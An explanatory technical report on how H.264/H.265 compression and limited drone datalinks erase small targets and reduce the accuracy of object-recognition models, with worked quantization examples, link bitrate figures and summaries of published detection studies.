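# How video compression and limited datalinks degrade machine recognition of targets

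## How drone video reaches a recognition model

Drones and surveillance aircraft film the ground continuously and send the footage over a datalink, the radio or satellite connection between the aircraft and a receiver. Armed forces call this footage full-motion video. Analysts watch it, and a growing share also goes through recognition models, which are neural networks trained to find and label vehicles, people or boats.

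A drone's camera produces far more data than the datalink can carry, so the drone compresses the video before sending it. Distance or interference may degrade the video further in transit. Transmitted quality means the quality of the video as received, which can be much worse than what the camera recorded. A model on the ground has only the received video to work with.

### From the sensor to the model

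A single frame of 1280 by 720 pixels, a common format for drone video, has 921,600 pixels. Cameras usually pass on brightness for every pixel at 8 bits and colour at a quarter of the resolution. This averages 12 bits per pixel, so the frame leaves the sensor as about 11 million bits.

An encoder on the aircraft then shrinks the video with a codec, a method of compressing and decompressing video such as H.264 or its successor H.265. The encoder codes one frame on its own and the following ones as changes from other frames. Such a run of frames is called a group of pictures. The encoder also rounds the picture information to coarse steps. This rounding, called quantization, causes most of the loss of detail. The radio sends the compressed video in packets, and a decoder on the ground rebuilds each frame from them. The rebuilt frame has the same 921,600 pixels as before compression, even though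 it has lost detail. It then goes to the model, often after another reduction to the model's input size.

For American military drones, US DOD's *Implementation Convention (IC) 1 for Unmanned System Interoperability Profile (USIP) 1* (2008) specifies much of this path, from the sensor to a ground control station or a portable video terminal. The video travels in internet packets of at most 1,500 bytes under the User Datagram Protocol (UDP). Haivision's *Addressing Video Degradation in ISR Workflows with SRT* explains that UDP has no handshake and no reliability mechanism, which makes it fast but means that it does not resend lost packets. Haivision sells an alternative, but this description of UDP is uncontroversial.

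A model on board the aircraft would take its copy of the frame between the sensor and the encoder, before any loss from compression or transmission. Video can be archived in two places. A recorder on the aircraft can store it at high quality for later. Shirey, Rao and Sundaram mention this option in *Optimizing Quality of Experience for Long-Range UAS Video Streaming* but set it aside for live use because the video arrives tens of minutes or even hours late. A recorder on the ground stores the decoder's output, including any damage. Only the recorder on the aircraft produces a clean archive, meaning high-quality stored imagery that never passed through the operational link. Training or testing a model on a clean archive therefore uses images that the model on the ground will not receive.

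Drone video may cross more than one datalink before it reaches a recognition model. Air Combat Command's *Communication Integration and Interoperability*, a US Air Force concept of operations from the 1990s, describes how the Predator drone's ground station passed video to other users over an intelligence network at 512 kbit/s, a third of the rate of the aircraft's satellite link. Users found that this video did not meet their minimum needs, and the military added a separate satellite broadcast for it. A model at a distant headquarters can therefore receive video that has been compressed twice.

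### Fitting the video to the link

At 15 frames per second, the example comes to

1280 × 720 × 15 × 12 = 165.9 million bits per second,

or about 166 Mbit/s uncompressed. Suppose the link leaves 0.8 Mbit/s for video, which is realistic for a small drone a few miles out. The compression ratio is then 166 / 0.8, about 207 to 1. Each frame has to fit into some 53,000 bits on average, or about five packets, where the sensor delivered 11 million.

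Bits per pixel expresses the same thing but allows comparison between picture sizes. It is the bitrate (the data the stream uses each second) divided by the number of pixels in the original video each second. Here that is 800,000 / 13,824,000, or 0.058, which gives the encoder roughly one bit for every 17 pixels.

In *Beyond H.264*, McGuinness, Balster and Priddy (2015) list three ways to reduce the data rate of surveillance drone video: heavy compression, lower resolution or a lower frame rate. Swartz, Wallace and colleagues considered the same options in *UAV Imagery Frame Rate and Resolution Requirements Study*, an older American study of human operators.

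Heavier compression uses coarser quantization, which keeps the picture's size and frame rate but loses fine detail. Halving the width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels, so each pixel sent gets 0.23 bits instead of 0.058, but a car 40 pixels long becomes 20 pixels long. Cutting the frame rate from 15 frames per second to 5 triples the data available for each frame, but a vehicle at 60 km/h then moves 3.3 metres between frames instead of 1.1, which makes it harder to follow. Real systems combine all three methods. The example already uses a reduced frame rate, since AWS gives 30 and 60 frames per second as the usual rates for full-motion video. The ratio would be 415 to 1 if measured against a camera recording 30 frames per second.

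Engineers can choose these settings, but the video also suffers unintended losses. Some packets never arrive, the link can carry nothing for seconds at a time, and damage to one frame can spread to later frames that build on it.

### What military standards expect

Military video standards offer one way to judge whether 207 to 1 is a lot. The Motion Imagery Standards Board writes them for the US Defense Department, the US intelligence agencies and NATO. Its main document, the Motion Imagery Standards Profile, specifies the permitted compression methods, file containers and metadata (data such as the aircraft's position and the camera's direction) so that one country's receiver can read another's video. NATO's own digital motion imagery standard is STANAG 4609, which member states carry into national rules. *Digitální zobrazování pohybu* (2023), from the Czech defence standards office (Úřad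 pro obrannou standardizaci, katalogizaci a státní ověřování jakosti), adopts the fifth edition of STANAG 4609 and draws on the board's 2019 profile.

The US Department of Defense's 2008 convention gives a nominal bit rate of 3 Mbit/s and a maximum compression ratio of 56 to 1 for standard-definition H.264 video, and calls for new systems to compress less than that. For high-definition H.264 video, the figures are 10 Mbit/s and 80 to 1. A ratio of 207 to 1 is about 3.7 times the standard-definition figure and 2.6 times the high-definition one.

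The compression ratio, however, depends on how one counts the uncompressed video. The figure of 56 to 1 assumes 16 bits per pixel, and with 12 bits it would be about 41 to 1. Measuring the compressed video in bits per pixel avoids this problem. Standard definition at 3 Mbit/s and 30 frames per second gets 0.29 bits per pixel, and 1920 by 1080 video at 10 Mbit/s and 30 frames per second gets 0.16. The example stream gets 0.058, a fifth of the first and about a third of the second. The convention is also old, and because H.265 needs fewer bits than H.264 for the same picture, a modern encoder would close part of that gap, though hardly a factor of five.

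### What the links carry

Large aircraft within sight of their ground station have the most bandwidth. Air Combat Command gives 274 Mbit/s for the Global Hawk's direct link, enough to send the example stream uncompressed. Within about 100 nautical miles, the Predator sent 30 frames per second over a 4.5 Mbit/s link. Beyond the horizon, it switched to a commercial satellite at 1.5 Mbit/s, and the frame rate fell to 7 frames per second. Planners hoped the Global Hawk would get up to 50 Mbit/s by satellite.

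Those figures are old, and newer official ones are scarce. Cubic's *Verified Multiband CDL, Legacy and Custom Waveform Transceivers* advertises up to 45 Mbit/s at up to 250 miles for radios that fit the Reaper, the Gray Eagle and the smaller Shadow, but this is the manufacturer's stated maximum, not a rate in service. The satellite operator Intelsat puts the link from surveillance aircraft to the ground at 1 to 20 Mbit/s, and calls at least 10 Mbit/s ideal for high-definition video alongside other traffic. The size of the aircraft's antenna is one of the limits on this rate. Intelsat (2023) describes a test in which a very small antenna sent high-definition video at 3.9 Mbit/s. American Reapers have since received a new satellite system, which *MQ-9 Upgrades Capability* (Harris, 2023) says improves their video, but the article gives no rate.

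In *Measuring Fixed Wing UAS Networks at Long Range*, Shirey, Rao and Sundaram (2020) flew a small fixed-wing drone in circles centred 1, 2, 3 and 4 miles from a ground station, using the kind of tactical radio that armed forces use. With an omnidirectional antenna at each end, the link averaged 5.03, 2.31, 0.97 and 1.32 Mbit/s respectively. A directional antenna on the ground, well over a metre long, raised the averages to between 10.8 and 15.4 Mbit/s, but someone has to carry it and keep it pointed at the aircraft.

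The link worked better at 4 miles than at 3 because the aircraft happened to spend more of the 4-mile test flying away from the station (58%, against 44% at 3 miles). The link was worse when the aircraft flew towards the station, because parts of the airframe got in the way and the antenna was weaker to the front.

The table below shows how the example video stream, 1280 by 720 pixels at 15 frames per second, would fare on each link if it could use the link's full capacity. The last row covers a Russian system discussed later.

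| Link | Bitrate (Mbit/s) | Compression ratio needed | Bits per pixel | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Hawk, satellite, planned maximum | 50 | 3:1 | 3.6 | Air Combat Command |
| Surveillance aircraft, satellite, typical range | 1–20 | 166:1 to 8:1 | 0.07–1.4 | Intelsat |
| Predator, line of sight, 1990s | 4.5 | 37:1 | 0.33 | Air Combat Command |
| Predator, satellite, 1990s | 1.5 | 107:1 | 0.11 | Air Combat Command |
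| Small drone, 1 mile | 5.03 | 33:1 | 0.36 | Shirey and colleagues |
| Small drone, 3 miles | 0.97 | 171:1 | 0.07 | Shirey and colleagues |
| MediaOneBox, trials | 0.025–0.07 | 6,600:1 to 2,400:1 | 0.002–0.005 | Lenta.ru's *В России разработали технологию управления дронами при слабой связи* (2026) |

The averages make the small drone's link look better than it is. *H.264 Format/Bitrate/Quality Tradeoff Study* (Kopansky, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2010) had already warned that air-to-ground rates can vary dramatically over short periods. On the fixed-wing flights, the rate repeatedly fell to zero for a second or more, and 5.6% of test signals were lost at 1 mile and 28.5% at 3 miles. An encoder set to the average of 0.97 Mbit/s would therefore send more data than the link could carry for part of every circle. The usual remedy is an adaptive encoder. The one in *Chimera* (Shirey, Rao and Sundaram)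 aims for a set bitrate and drops below it whenever the link slows. Picture quality therefore changes within a single flight, and the same parked truck may reach the model sharp on one half of a three-minute circle and smeared on the other.

These flights provide only limited evidence about military video. The researchers measured bitrates with a protocol that resends lost packets and slows down when packets are lost, whereas a UDP stream keeps going with data missing, so the measurements apply only roughly to UDP video. The aircraft also had a clear line of sight and faced no interference from an adversary.

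How much jamming reduces the video bitrate is a major unknown. *SATCOM Supply Versus Demand and the Impact on Remotely Piloted Aircraft ISR* (Baghal, 2016) notes that the commercial satellites carrying Predator and Reaper video had no protection against jamming, and cites 50 documented cases of interference with satellite links used by the US military over 16 months of the Iraq war. The lost bitrate can't be calculated from that count. But a jammer lowers the signal-to-noise ratio, as distance does, and on the fixed-wing flights the bitrate fell with that ratio until the link cut out. A jammed drone at 1 mile may therefore have a link like that of an unjammed drone much further away. The Russian firm Sektor has announced a receiver that it says can pick up a drone's video through electronic interference, according to Lenta.ru's *Российские дроны примут изображение сквозь помехи* (2026).

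Another Russian product, MediaOneBox, compresses video to fit a weak link. According to Белый (2026), in the October 2026 Izvestia article *Пилотная погода*, it can carry commands and video at 25 kbit/s and above. CNews' *Российские БПЛА перестанут зависеть от мощности спутникового сигнала* (2026) identifies the developer as DataVision. Lenta.ru reports that the hardware weighs about 50 grams and adjusts the compression to the connection speed, and that an operator received video at 25 to 70 kbit/s in trials.

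At 25 kbit/s the example stream would need a compression ratio of about 6,600 to 1, which no ordinary codec will deliver in usable form. The video must have a much smaller picture or a much lower frame rate, and probably both. Lenta.ru gives neither figure, but a frame of 320 by 180 pixels sent five times a second would get 0.09 bits per pixel, which is tight but feasible. Such video may well be enough for steering a drone, but that does not show that a model on the ground could find a vehicle in it. This is probably why the same module can run a neural network on board and recognize objects before compression.

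### Measures of accuracy

Classification means naming what a picture shows. Detection is harder because the model must also find each object. It draws a box around each one and attaches a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. Researchers compare these boxes with boxes that people drew by hand.

The model's box is compared with the true box by their overlap, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box measures 40 by 20 pixels and the model's box is the same size but 4 pixels to the right, they share 720 pixels and cover 880, so the overlap is 0.82. Many tests count a box as a hit if the overlap is at least 0.5.

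Suppose a scene contains five vehicles and the model returns four boxes. In order of confidence, they are a hit, a hit, a false alarm and a hit.

- Precision is the share of the model's boxes that are right: 3 of 4, or 0.75.
- Recall is the share of the targets present that the model finds: 3 of 5, or 0.60.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.67.

All three depend on the minimum confidence set for a box to count. Average precision (AP) avoids that choice by using the whole ranked list. At the three hits, the precision so far is 1, 1 and 0.75. The two vehicles the model never found count as zero. Dividing the sum by the five vehicles gives 0.55, which many papers write as 55.

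Now suppose heavy compression blurs the same scene, and the two least confident boxes disappear, the false alarm and one hit. Recall and AP both drop to 0.40, but precision rises to 1.0. A model can look more reliable on a bad picture simply because it outputs fewer boxes, so precision without recall is close to useless for judging a datalink.

Studies also differ in how they calculate AP. Some use a single overlap threshold of 0.5, while others average over a series of thresholds up to 0.95, which gives lower figures and penalizes badly placed boxes more. For several object classes, researchers usually report the mean over all of them (mAP), which can hide a sharp drop in AP for a rare class. The same placement error also reduces overlap more for small targets. The 4-pixel error that left the large box at 0.82 reduces a box of 12 by 6 pixels to exactly 0.5, and one more pixel of error makes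 it a miss at that threshold.

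## What low-bitrate coding removes from a small target

At 0.058 bits per pixel, an encoder can't encode most of the picture from scratch. It copies what it can from earlier frames and neighbouring pixels, and uses its few bits for the largest remaining differences. A small, faint vehicle produces only a small difference, so it gets low priority. H.264 and H.265 share this design, and American military video uses both, so the mechanics below apply to military and civilian video alike.

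### From prediction to deblocking

The encoder divides each frame into blocks. H.264 uses macroblocks of 16 by 16 pixels, while an H.265 (HEVC) encoder can choose units of 16, 32 or 64 pixels on a side. *Overview of the H.264/AVC Video Coding Standard* (Wiegand, Sullivan and colleagues, 2003) and *Overview of the High Efficiency Video Coding (HEVC) Standard* (Sullivan, Ohm and colleagues, 2012) describe much the same steps after this division.

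The encoder first predicts each block from neighboring pixels in the same frame or from another frame shifted by a motion vector. It then subtracts the prediction from the actual block and passes only the difference, called the residual, to the next step.

The transform rewrites the residual as a sum of wave patterns, from a flat patch to fine ripples. Each coefficient gives the strength of one pattern. H.264 began with transforms of 4 by 4 pixels. *The H.264/AVC Advanced Video Coding Standard* (Sullivan, Topiwala and Luthra, 2004) describes the extensions that added 8 by 8 transforms. H.265 goes up to 32 by 32.

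Quantization then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number, which Richardson (2003), in *H.264 / MPEG-4 Part 10*, writes as round(coefficient / step). The decoder multiplies back. A coefficient smaller than half a step becomes zero, and the decoder has no way to recover it. A quantization parameter (QP) from 0 to 51 sets the step, which doubles for every 6 units in both codecs:

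step ≈ 2^((QP − 4) / 6)

Raising the quantization parameter by one unit makes the quantization step about 12% larger and, by a rule of thumb from Wiegand and colleagues, cuts the bitrate by roughly 12%. The constant rate factor (CRF) setting in common encoders controls this parameter over a whole video, and a higher CRF also means coarser steps.

Entropy coding packs the resulting numbers without further loss, using short codes for common values. Long runs of zeros take almost no bits. A lone coefficient for a fine ripple takes more, because the encoder also has to send its position, and an encoder that balances bit count against error will often drop it.

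Finally, a deblocking filter smooths the joins between blocks. It smooths a jump in brightness only if the jump is small enough for coarse quantization to have caused it. According to Vcodex's *H.264/AVC Loop Filter*, sharp contrasts therefore mostly survive while block edges in smooth areas fade. The filter's thresholds rise with the quantization parameter, so in heavily compressed video it can smooth away the real edge of a faint target if that edge lies on a join. H.265 adds another filter that can darken pixels brighter than their neighbours and brighten darker ones. The encoder typically chooses these corrections to suit a whole region, so nothing prevents them from dimming a single bright pixel.

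Video coding standards define only the decoder, so even a crude encoder can conform. Two drones that both send H.264 at 1 Mbit/s may therefore lose different targets.

### A target of 4 by 2 pixels

Take an 8 by 8 block with a target 4 pixels wide and 2 high in the middle, 12 grey levels brighter than a flat background. Suppose the encoder has predicted the background perfectly. The residual is then 12 in eight pixels and 0 in the other 56. The transform is

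F(u,v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ f(x,y) cos((2x+1)uπ/16) cos((2y+1)vπ/16)

where f(x,y) is the residual, the sum runs over all 64 pixels, and C is 1/√2 for index 0 and 1 otherwise. Higher u means finer horizontal variation, and higher v finer vertical variation. (The codecs use whole-number approximations of this formula.) For u = v = 0 it reduces to the sum of the pixels divided by 8, or 96 / 8 = 12. The target sits symmetrically in the block, so most coefficients are zero. These twelve remain:

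| | u = 0 | u = 2 | u = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 12.0 | −11.1 | 4.6 |
| v = 2 | −15.7 | 14.5 | −6.0 |
| v = 4 | 12.0 | −11.1 | 4.6 |
| v = 6 | −6.5 | 6.0 | −2.5 |

At a quantization step of 16, the largest coefficient gives −15.7 / 16 = −0.98, which rounds to −1, and the decoder reconstructs it as −16. The coefficient of 4.6 gives 0.29, which rounds to 0. The next table lists the decoded values along either of the target's two rows, in grey levels above the background, with halves rounded away from zero.

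| Step | QP | Coefficients left | Rebuilt row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12 | 0, 0, 12, 12, 12, 12, 0, 0 |
| 8 | 22 | 11 | 2, 0, 14, 12, 12, 14, 0, 2 |
| 16 | 28 | 6 | −2, 3, 10, 15, 15, 10, 3, −2 |
| 64 | 40 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

At a quantization step of 8, the target is nearly intact. At 16, it is a bright core with soft ends, and faint bands of up to 3 grey levels appear at the top and bottom of the block, where the original had nothing. At 64, the decoder returns a flat block that has lost even the slight rise in average brightness caused by the target.

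The target would vanish at a step of 32, because 15.7 is just under half the step. For any trace to survive a step of 64, the target would have to be about 25 grey levels brighter than the ground. Plain rounding also understates the loss, since many real encoders round small coefficients down more readily.

### Why some targets vanish sooner

Every coefficient scales with the target's contrast. If the same target is only 6 grey levels brighter than the ground, its largest coefficient is 7.8, and a quantization step of 16 erases the target. Thermal video can lose contrast before it reaches the codec. Range Commanders Council's *Image Compression* (2023), a study for American military test ranges, notes that infrared cameras deliver 14 bits per pixel while ordinary codecs take 8. Mapping the full range evenly merges every 64 camera levels into one.

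Size has a similar effect. From twice the distance, the target covers 2 by 1 pixels and its largest coefficient is 5.4. Targets this small are extreme, but small targets are common in aerial images. *Spend the Bits Where the Tiny Objects Are* (Qi, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that 36% of the labelled objects in one drone test set cover less area than a 16-by-16-pixel square. A large vehicle survives compression much better. With the same 12 levels of contrast, a block entirely inside a vehicle 40 pixels long has a single coefficient of 96. That coefficient survives a step of 64, so the vehicle appears as a patch of roughly the right brightness.

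A thin shape spreads its energy over many weak, fine patterns. If the 4 by 2 target is reduced to a bar one pixel high, only one coefficient survives a quantization step of 16. The decoder then draws that coefficient's pattern across the entire block as horizontal stripes up to 3 grey levels strong, and the bar is unrecognizable. In *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems*, O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues (2022) found that detection of bicycles and motorcycles suffered most under heavy compression. They suggest that compression destroys these slender shapes, while vehicles keep their general form.

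Whether a target survives also depends on its position in the block grid, which makes losses look erratic. If the original target sits on the corner where four blocks meet, each block holds a piece of 2 by 1 pixels with a largest coefficient of 5.3. A step of 16 removes all four pieces, although the same target survived in the middle of a block. Transform size has a comparable effect. In a 32 by 32 transform, no coefficient of this target can exceed 6, so H.265's large transforms, which save many bits on smooth ground, can erase it at the same step. A good encoder may switch to smaller transforms there if preserving the target justifies the extra bits.

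Low-bitrate coding can also misplace or smear a moving target. If the target moves one pixel to the right against the ground, and the encoder gives the whole block the motion of the ground, the prediction puts the target one pixel too far back. The correction covers only four pixels, two to erase the tail and two to draw the new front, and its largest coefficient is 10.2. Any quantization step above about 20 removes the whole correction, so the target stays where it was relative to the ground. If only part of the correction survives, the target smears. A separate motion vector for the target would avoid this, but it also takes bits.

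Colour is weak evidence for targets of this size. Each colour sample covers 2 by 2 pixels and, as the Range Commanders Council describes, averages their colour. In the worked example, the target's two rows fall into different pairs of rows, so each colour sample is half target and half background, which halves the target's colour contrast before the codec quantizes anything.

### When every block needs bits

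An encoder uses the fewest bits on a block when it skips it. It sends no residual, and the decoder fills the block from an earlier frame, using motion it infers from neighbouring blocks. Wiegand and colleagues point out that skipped blocks can represent unchanged areas, and even a slow, steady pan, with very few bits.

Skipping can also hide a target that has just appeared. If the encoder skips a 16 by 16 macroblock and leaves out the 4 by 2 target, the mean squared error is 8 × 12² / 256 = 4.5, equivalent to about 2 grey levels per pixel. An encoder that minimizes average error can therefore save bits by skipping the block while adding very little error, because its error measure doesn't account for what the eight pixels represent.

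How many blocks the encoder can skip depends largely on how the camera moves. Each frame of the example stream has about 53,000 bits for 3,600 macroblocks. If the camera is still and 90% of the blocks need almost no bits, the other 360 get about 148 each. When the aircraft circles, the view rotates and changes scale, and tall objects shift against the ground. The encoder can no longer predict the picture well by simply shifting blocks, so nearly every block has a residual. Spread over all 3,600 blocks, the same bits come to about 15 per block. The signs alone of the six coefficients that survive a step of 16 would take six of those bits.

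When the camera starts to move, rate control, the part of the encoder that keeps the stream within its bitrate, raises the quantization parameter. As a rule of thumb, each one-unit increase cuts the bitrate by about 12%, so a tenfold cut in bits per block takes about 20 units, which raises the quantization step from 8 to about 80. This stretches the rule well beyond a single unit, and real encoders behave less neatly, but fewer bits per block still mean coarser quantization. A target that was visible while the camera held still can therefore disappear once it moves, so bitrates that suit a fixed security camera are a poor guide to what a drone needs.

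### Removed detail and false structure

The rounding in quantization removes detail and also adds structure that was not in the scene. *PEA265* (2019), a database of H.265 video in which viewers labelled the artifacts, sorts them into the six types below. The causes come mainly from *Characterizing Perceptual Artifacts in Compressed Video Streams* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2014). Both works are about what human viewers notice, so the last column, on recognition models, is an inference.

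| Artifact | Cause | Likely effect on recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring | Small coefficients become zero; deblocking smooths the joins | Missed targets |
| Blocking | Neighbouring blocks come back at different brightness | False straight edges and corners |
| Ringing | Sharp edges lose some of their coefficients | False ripples beside roads, roofs and vehicles |
| Colour bleeding | Colour has lower resolution than brightness | Wrong colour at a target's outline |
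| Flickering | Errors change from frame to frame, or when a new group of pictures starts | Detections that come and go |
| Floating | The encoder skips textured blocks while the camera moves slowly | False movement |

Blocking can be particularly misleading in aerial video, where a vehicle often appears as little more than a small bright or dark rectangle. Motion compensation can also carry an old block edge into the middle of a block in the next frame, where the deblocking filter isn't applied. In floating, trees or water seem to slide against the ground at the camera's speed and in the opposite direction. This matters most to systems that use movement to find targets. Zeng and colleagues found floating more pronounced in H.264 than in H.265.

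Direct evidence links lost detail to missed targets. In *On the Impact of Lossy Image and Video Compression*, Poyser and colleagues (2020) report that a detector found fewer objects, with less confidence, as compression grew stronger. The evidence that false structure causes false alarms is thinner. *Estimating performance limits for automatic target recognition in compressed video*, by Kerekes, Vijaya Kumar and Sims, is an unusually relevant test because it used infrared video of tanks and trucks that a missile seeker filmed from a helicopter. Under the strongest compression, the scores for the true target and for everything else moved closer together. A narrower gap produces more misses or more false alarms, depending on the threshold, but lower scores for the true target could explain it without any false structure.

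### When mild compression does no harm

The rounding that erases faint targets also erases sensor noise. Noise varies randomly from pixel to pixel, so the transform spreads it over all 64 coefficients. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 grey levels, it has the same standard deviation in each coefficient, and a step of 8 sets everything between −4 and 4 to zero. This removes about 95% of the coefficients that contain only noise, while the target in the worked example keeps eleven of its twelve, so the model receives a cleaner picture of the target. By a step of 32 the target is gone too, so the range of useful steps is narrow, and for a fainter target there may be none.

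Some measurements fit this account. O'Byrne and colleagues tested a detector on 50 surveillance videos and got an average F1 of 0.89 at CRF 22, the lightest compression, and 0.90 at CRF 32. They suggest noise removal as a possible reason, but a difference of 0.01 could easily be due to chance. In the missile-seeker video, compression up to about 6 to 1 did no significant harm and often improved recognition slightly. However, Kerekes and colleagues built each recognizer from uncompressed frames of the same sequence it was tested on, which made the conditions favourable.

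*The impact of JPEG2000 lossy compression on the scientific quality of radio astronomy imagery* (2014) reports a stronger effect. A search program found up to 3% more of the known radio sources after compression, and the additional sources included faint ones. JPEG2000 is a different kind of codec and radio data look nothing like images of a road, but the result supports the general mechanism.

Mild compression can also leave results unchanged because other errors are larger. When the Range Commanders Council had people mark the tip and tail of a missile in test-range video, their error was the same at 20 to 1 as without compression, because unsteady hands and turbulent air mattered more. There is little reason to expect the same for a circling drone that has to compress its video by 207 to 1, where rate control pushes the quantization step far beyond the range that removes only noise.

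### Which cues disappear first

Detection requires a target to stand out from its surroundings. Classification, such as telling a truck from a car, also requires the target's outline and proportions. Identification means determining the particular type, such as an M60 tank, which can depend on seeing a gun barrel or the spacing of the wheels.

For a large vehicle, these cues disappear in reverse order. The barrel disappears early because it is thin and its coefficients are weak. The corners soften next. The overall patch of brightness lasts longest, as expected from its coefficient of 96, and a model may still detect a vehicle when nobody could identify its type from the picture. A target of 4 by 2 pixels loses its cues almost together, because it has no inner detail and its outline and contrast depend on the same few coefficients.

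Designers of drone detectors also emphasize fine detail. According to *UAV-DETR* (2025), fine edges and texture are crucial for small objects, and the surroundings become important when those details fail. *YOLO12-MambaScan* (2026) likewise builds a detector around fine detail. Neither paper studies compression, but quantization at a low bitrate removes this detail. The surroundings may survive compression better, because a road is large and usually contrasts well with the land beside it. A blurred patch is then easier to recognize as a vehicle on a road than in scrub.

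Poyser and colleagues report that the objects their detector still found under strong compression kept their correct labels. *Picking Up Quantization Steps for Compressed Image Classification* (2023) gives examples of single photographs whose label changed after only slight JPEG compression. These findings are compatible because the objects a detector still finds are the easy ones, and telling a car from a person takes less detail than choosing among the many similar categories of a large photo collection. Identifying a type of tank is closer to the second task, so a model that still labels every vehicle correctly as a vehicle may already be unreliable at identifying the type.

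## How recognition accuracy falls as the bitrate falls

Coarse quantization erases small and faint targets before large ones. To find out how many targets a model will miss at a given bitrate, such as 0.8 Mbit/s, researchers measure a rate–accuracy curve, which plots recognition accuracy against bitrate or bits per pixel. They encode the same scenes at several settings, run the same model on every version and score its output against the same labels.

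Many published curves of recognition accuracy against bitrate are nearly flat at high bitrates, because extra data no longer helps the model. Below some bitrate, they bend and then fall steeply. The bitrate at which this bend, or knee, occurs matters most for a datalink, and it depends on the model, the codec and the scenes.

### One setting, many bitrates

Many studies control the encoder through its CRF setting, which keeps picture quality roughly steady and lets the bitrate vary with the scene. A datalink instead limits the bitrate, so the quality varies.

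Suppose CRF 32 takes 0.2 Mbit/s for a fixed camera above a road and 1.6 Mbit/s for a drone circling the same road. On a 0.2 Mbit/s link, the fixed camera can stay at CRF 32, but the drone has to cut its bitrate to an eighth. That takes about 16 CRF units, by the rule of thumb that each unit cuts the bitrate by 12%, so the drone ends up near CRF 48. A car that is clear in the fixed camera's video may then be missing from the drone's, even though both streams run at 0.2 Mbit/s.

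For this reason, O'Byrne and colleagues warn that the average bitrates in their surveillance test mean little in absolute terms. Losses also differ between scenes at the same CRF. The F1 scores of their 50 videos were close together up to CRF 37, but at CRF 47 results ranged from decent to poor depending on the scene. The lower end of an average curve therefore describes few individual scenes well.

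In *Understanding How Video Quality Affects Object Detection Algorithms* (2019), Aqqa, Mantini and Shah set both a CRF and a bitrate cap. At CRF 29, lowering the cap from 2 to 1 Mbit/s increased the accuracy loss of Faster R-CNN, an older detector, from 31.5% to 38.7%. At CRF 47, the same change made almost no difference (78.2% against 78.4%), presumably because the video already fitted under the lower cap.

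### Infrared vehicles from a missile seeker

The infrared test by Kerekes and colleagues is the only video test here that used military targets. It dates from 2005, so its recognizers are outdated, but the footage is still relevant. The footage consists of about 50 sequences, each 128 by 128 pixels and eight to ten seconds long. A target is 3 to 5 pixels across when the helicopter starts its approach and 30 to 40 at the end. Each sequence has one uncompressed version and six compressed with H.264.

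One sequence took 3,932 kbit/s uncompressed and 60 kbit/s at its most compressed, a ratio of 65 to 1. Recognition was unharmed up to a ratio of about 6 to 1 but fell clearly at the strongest compression levels. Two levels in between have published ratios of 36 to 1 and 50 to 1, but their bitrates of 158 and 115 kbit/s give about 25 to 1 and 34 to 1, so bits per pixel is a safer guide. The 6 to 1 version has 1.36 bits per pixel, the next one 0.63, and the most compressed one 0.12, which is twice the 0.058 of the example drone stream.

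That knee, at around 1 bit per pixel, probably doesn't apply to every drone video. A tank 40 pixels long takes up a large part of a 128 by 128 pixel frame. A 1280 by 720 frame has far more smooth ground, which takes few bits to encode and leaves more for the target.

How much accuracy falls also depends on the recognizer. Kerekes and colleagues used correlation filters, which are templates that a computer slides across the picture. At each position, the computer multiplies the template by the pixels beneath it and adds up the products. A sharp peak in the result marks a likely target. Because the target looks larger as it gets closer, they used a bank of filters, each covering a different range of sizes. In a sequence with an M60 tank and a truck, a bank of seven filters recognized the tank almost perfectly at every compression level, even 65 to 1. The filters were built from that same sequence,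 so this result is closer to an upper limit than to what an operator could expect.

Kerekes and colleagues also tried to predict the loss without building a recognizer, by measuring how well the pixels still separate targets from everything else. Their measure is the Fisher ratio:

F = (m₁ − m₂)² / (s₁² + s₂²)

To calculate it, they cut a patch around the target in each frame, plus 25 patches of background and any other vehicles. They then looked for the pixel weights that best separate target from non-target patches. Applying the weights to a patch gives it a single score. Here m₁ and m₂ are the average scores of target and non-target patches, and s₁² and s₂² are the variances.

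Suppose targets average 10 and background 4, and both variances are 4. F is then 36 / 8 = 4.5. If compression blurs the target until its average drops to 7, F falls to 9 / 8, or about 1.1. But if the same compression also removes noise and lowers both variances to 1, F is 9 / 2 = 4.5. The target has lost half its contrast but is as easy to separate from the background as before. This is one way accuracy can stay the same as the bitrate falls and the picture gets worse.

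Most of the measured Fisher curves turned clearly downwards after the 13 to 1 level, which roughly matched the recognizers' results. However, some groups of frames gave misleading curves, and groups from the end of an approach contained very few pictures. Kerekes and colleagues had no formula for converting the Fisher ratio into a detection rate. The ratio also measures only what a fixed weighting of pixels can separate, while a neural network can use more complicated patterns. A falling Fisher ratio can give early warning with little computation, but it can't replace a test of the actual model.

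### Surveillance cameras

O'Byrne and colleagues tested a version of the neural network detector YOLOv5 that they had trained to find people, bikes and vehicles. They labelled 5,790 frames by hand and averaged the results across the 50 videos.

| CRF | Average bitrate (Mbit/s) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.32 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 37 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| 42 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| 47 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

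The bitrate fell by 85% between CRF 22 and CRF 37, but F1 barely changed. Cutting the remaining bitrate by about two thirds, to 0.12 Mbit/s, lowered F1 by 0.13.

The detector lost small objects first. It shrinks every frame to fit 544 by 544 pixels. At that scale, 90% of the people it missed at CRF 22 had a bounding-box diagonal of less than about 112 pixels. At CRF 47 the threshold rose to 166 pixels, so compression had begun to hide larger people too. Targets filmed from the air are far smaller than this. A car 40 pixels long in a frame 1,280 pixels wide would be only 17 pixels long once the frame was shrunk.

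Accuracy also fell sharply for night scenes, unevenly lit scenes and fast-moving vehicles. These results fit the way the codecs treat low contrast and movement.

Aqqa and colleagues found no range of compression over which accuracy stayed flat. They recorded 30 uncompressed videos with a surveillance camera and ran four detectors on compressed copies. With the bitrate capped at 2 Mbit/s, mAP had already fallen by 17% to 32% at CRF 29, depending on the detector. At CRF 47 it had fallen by 55% to 78%.

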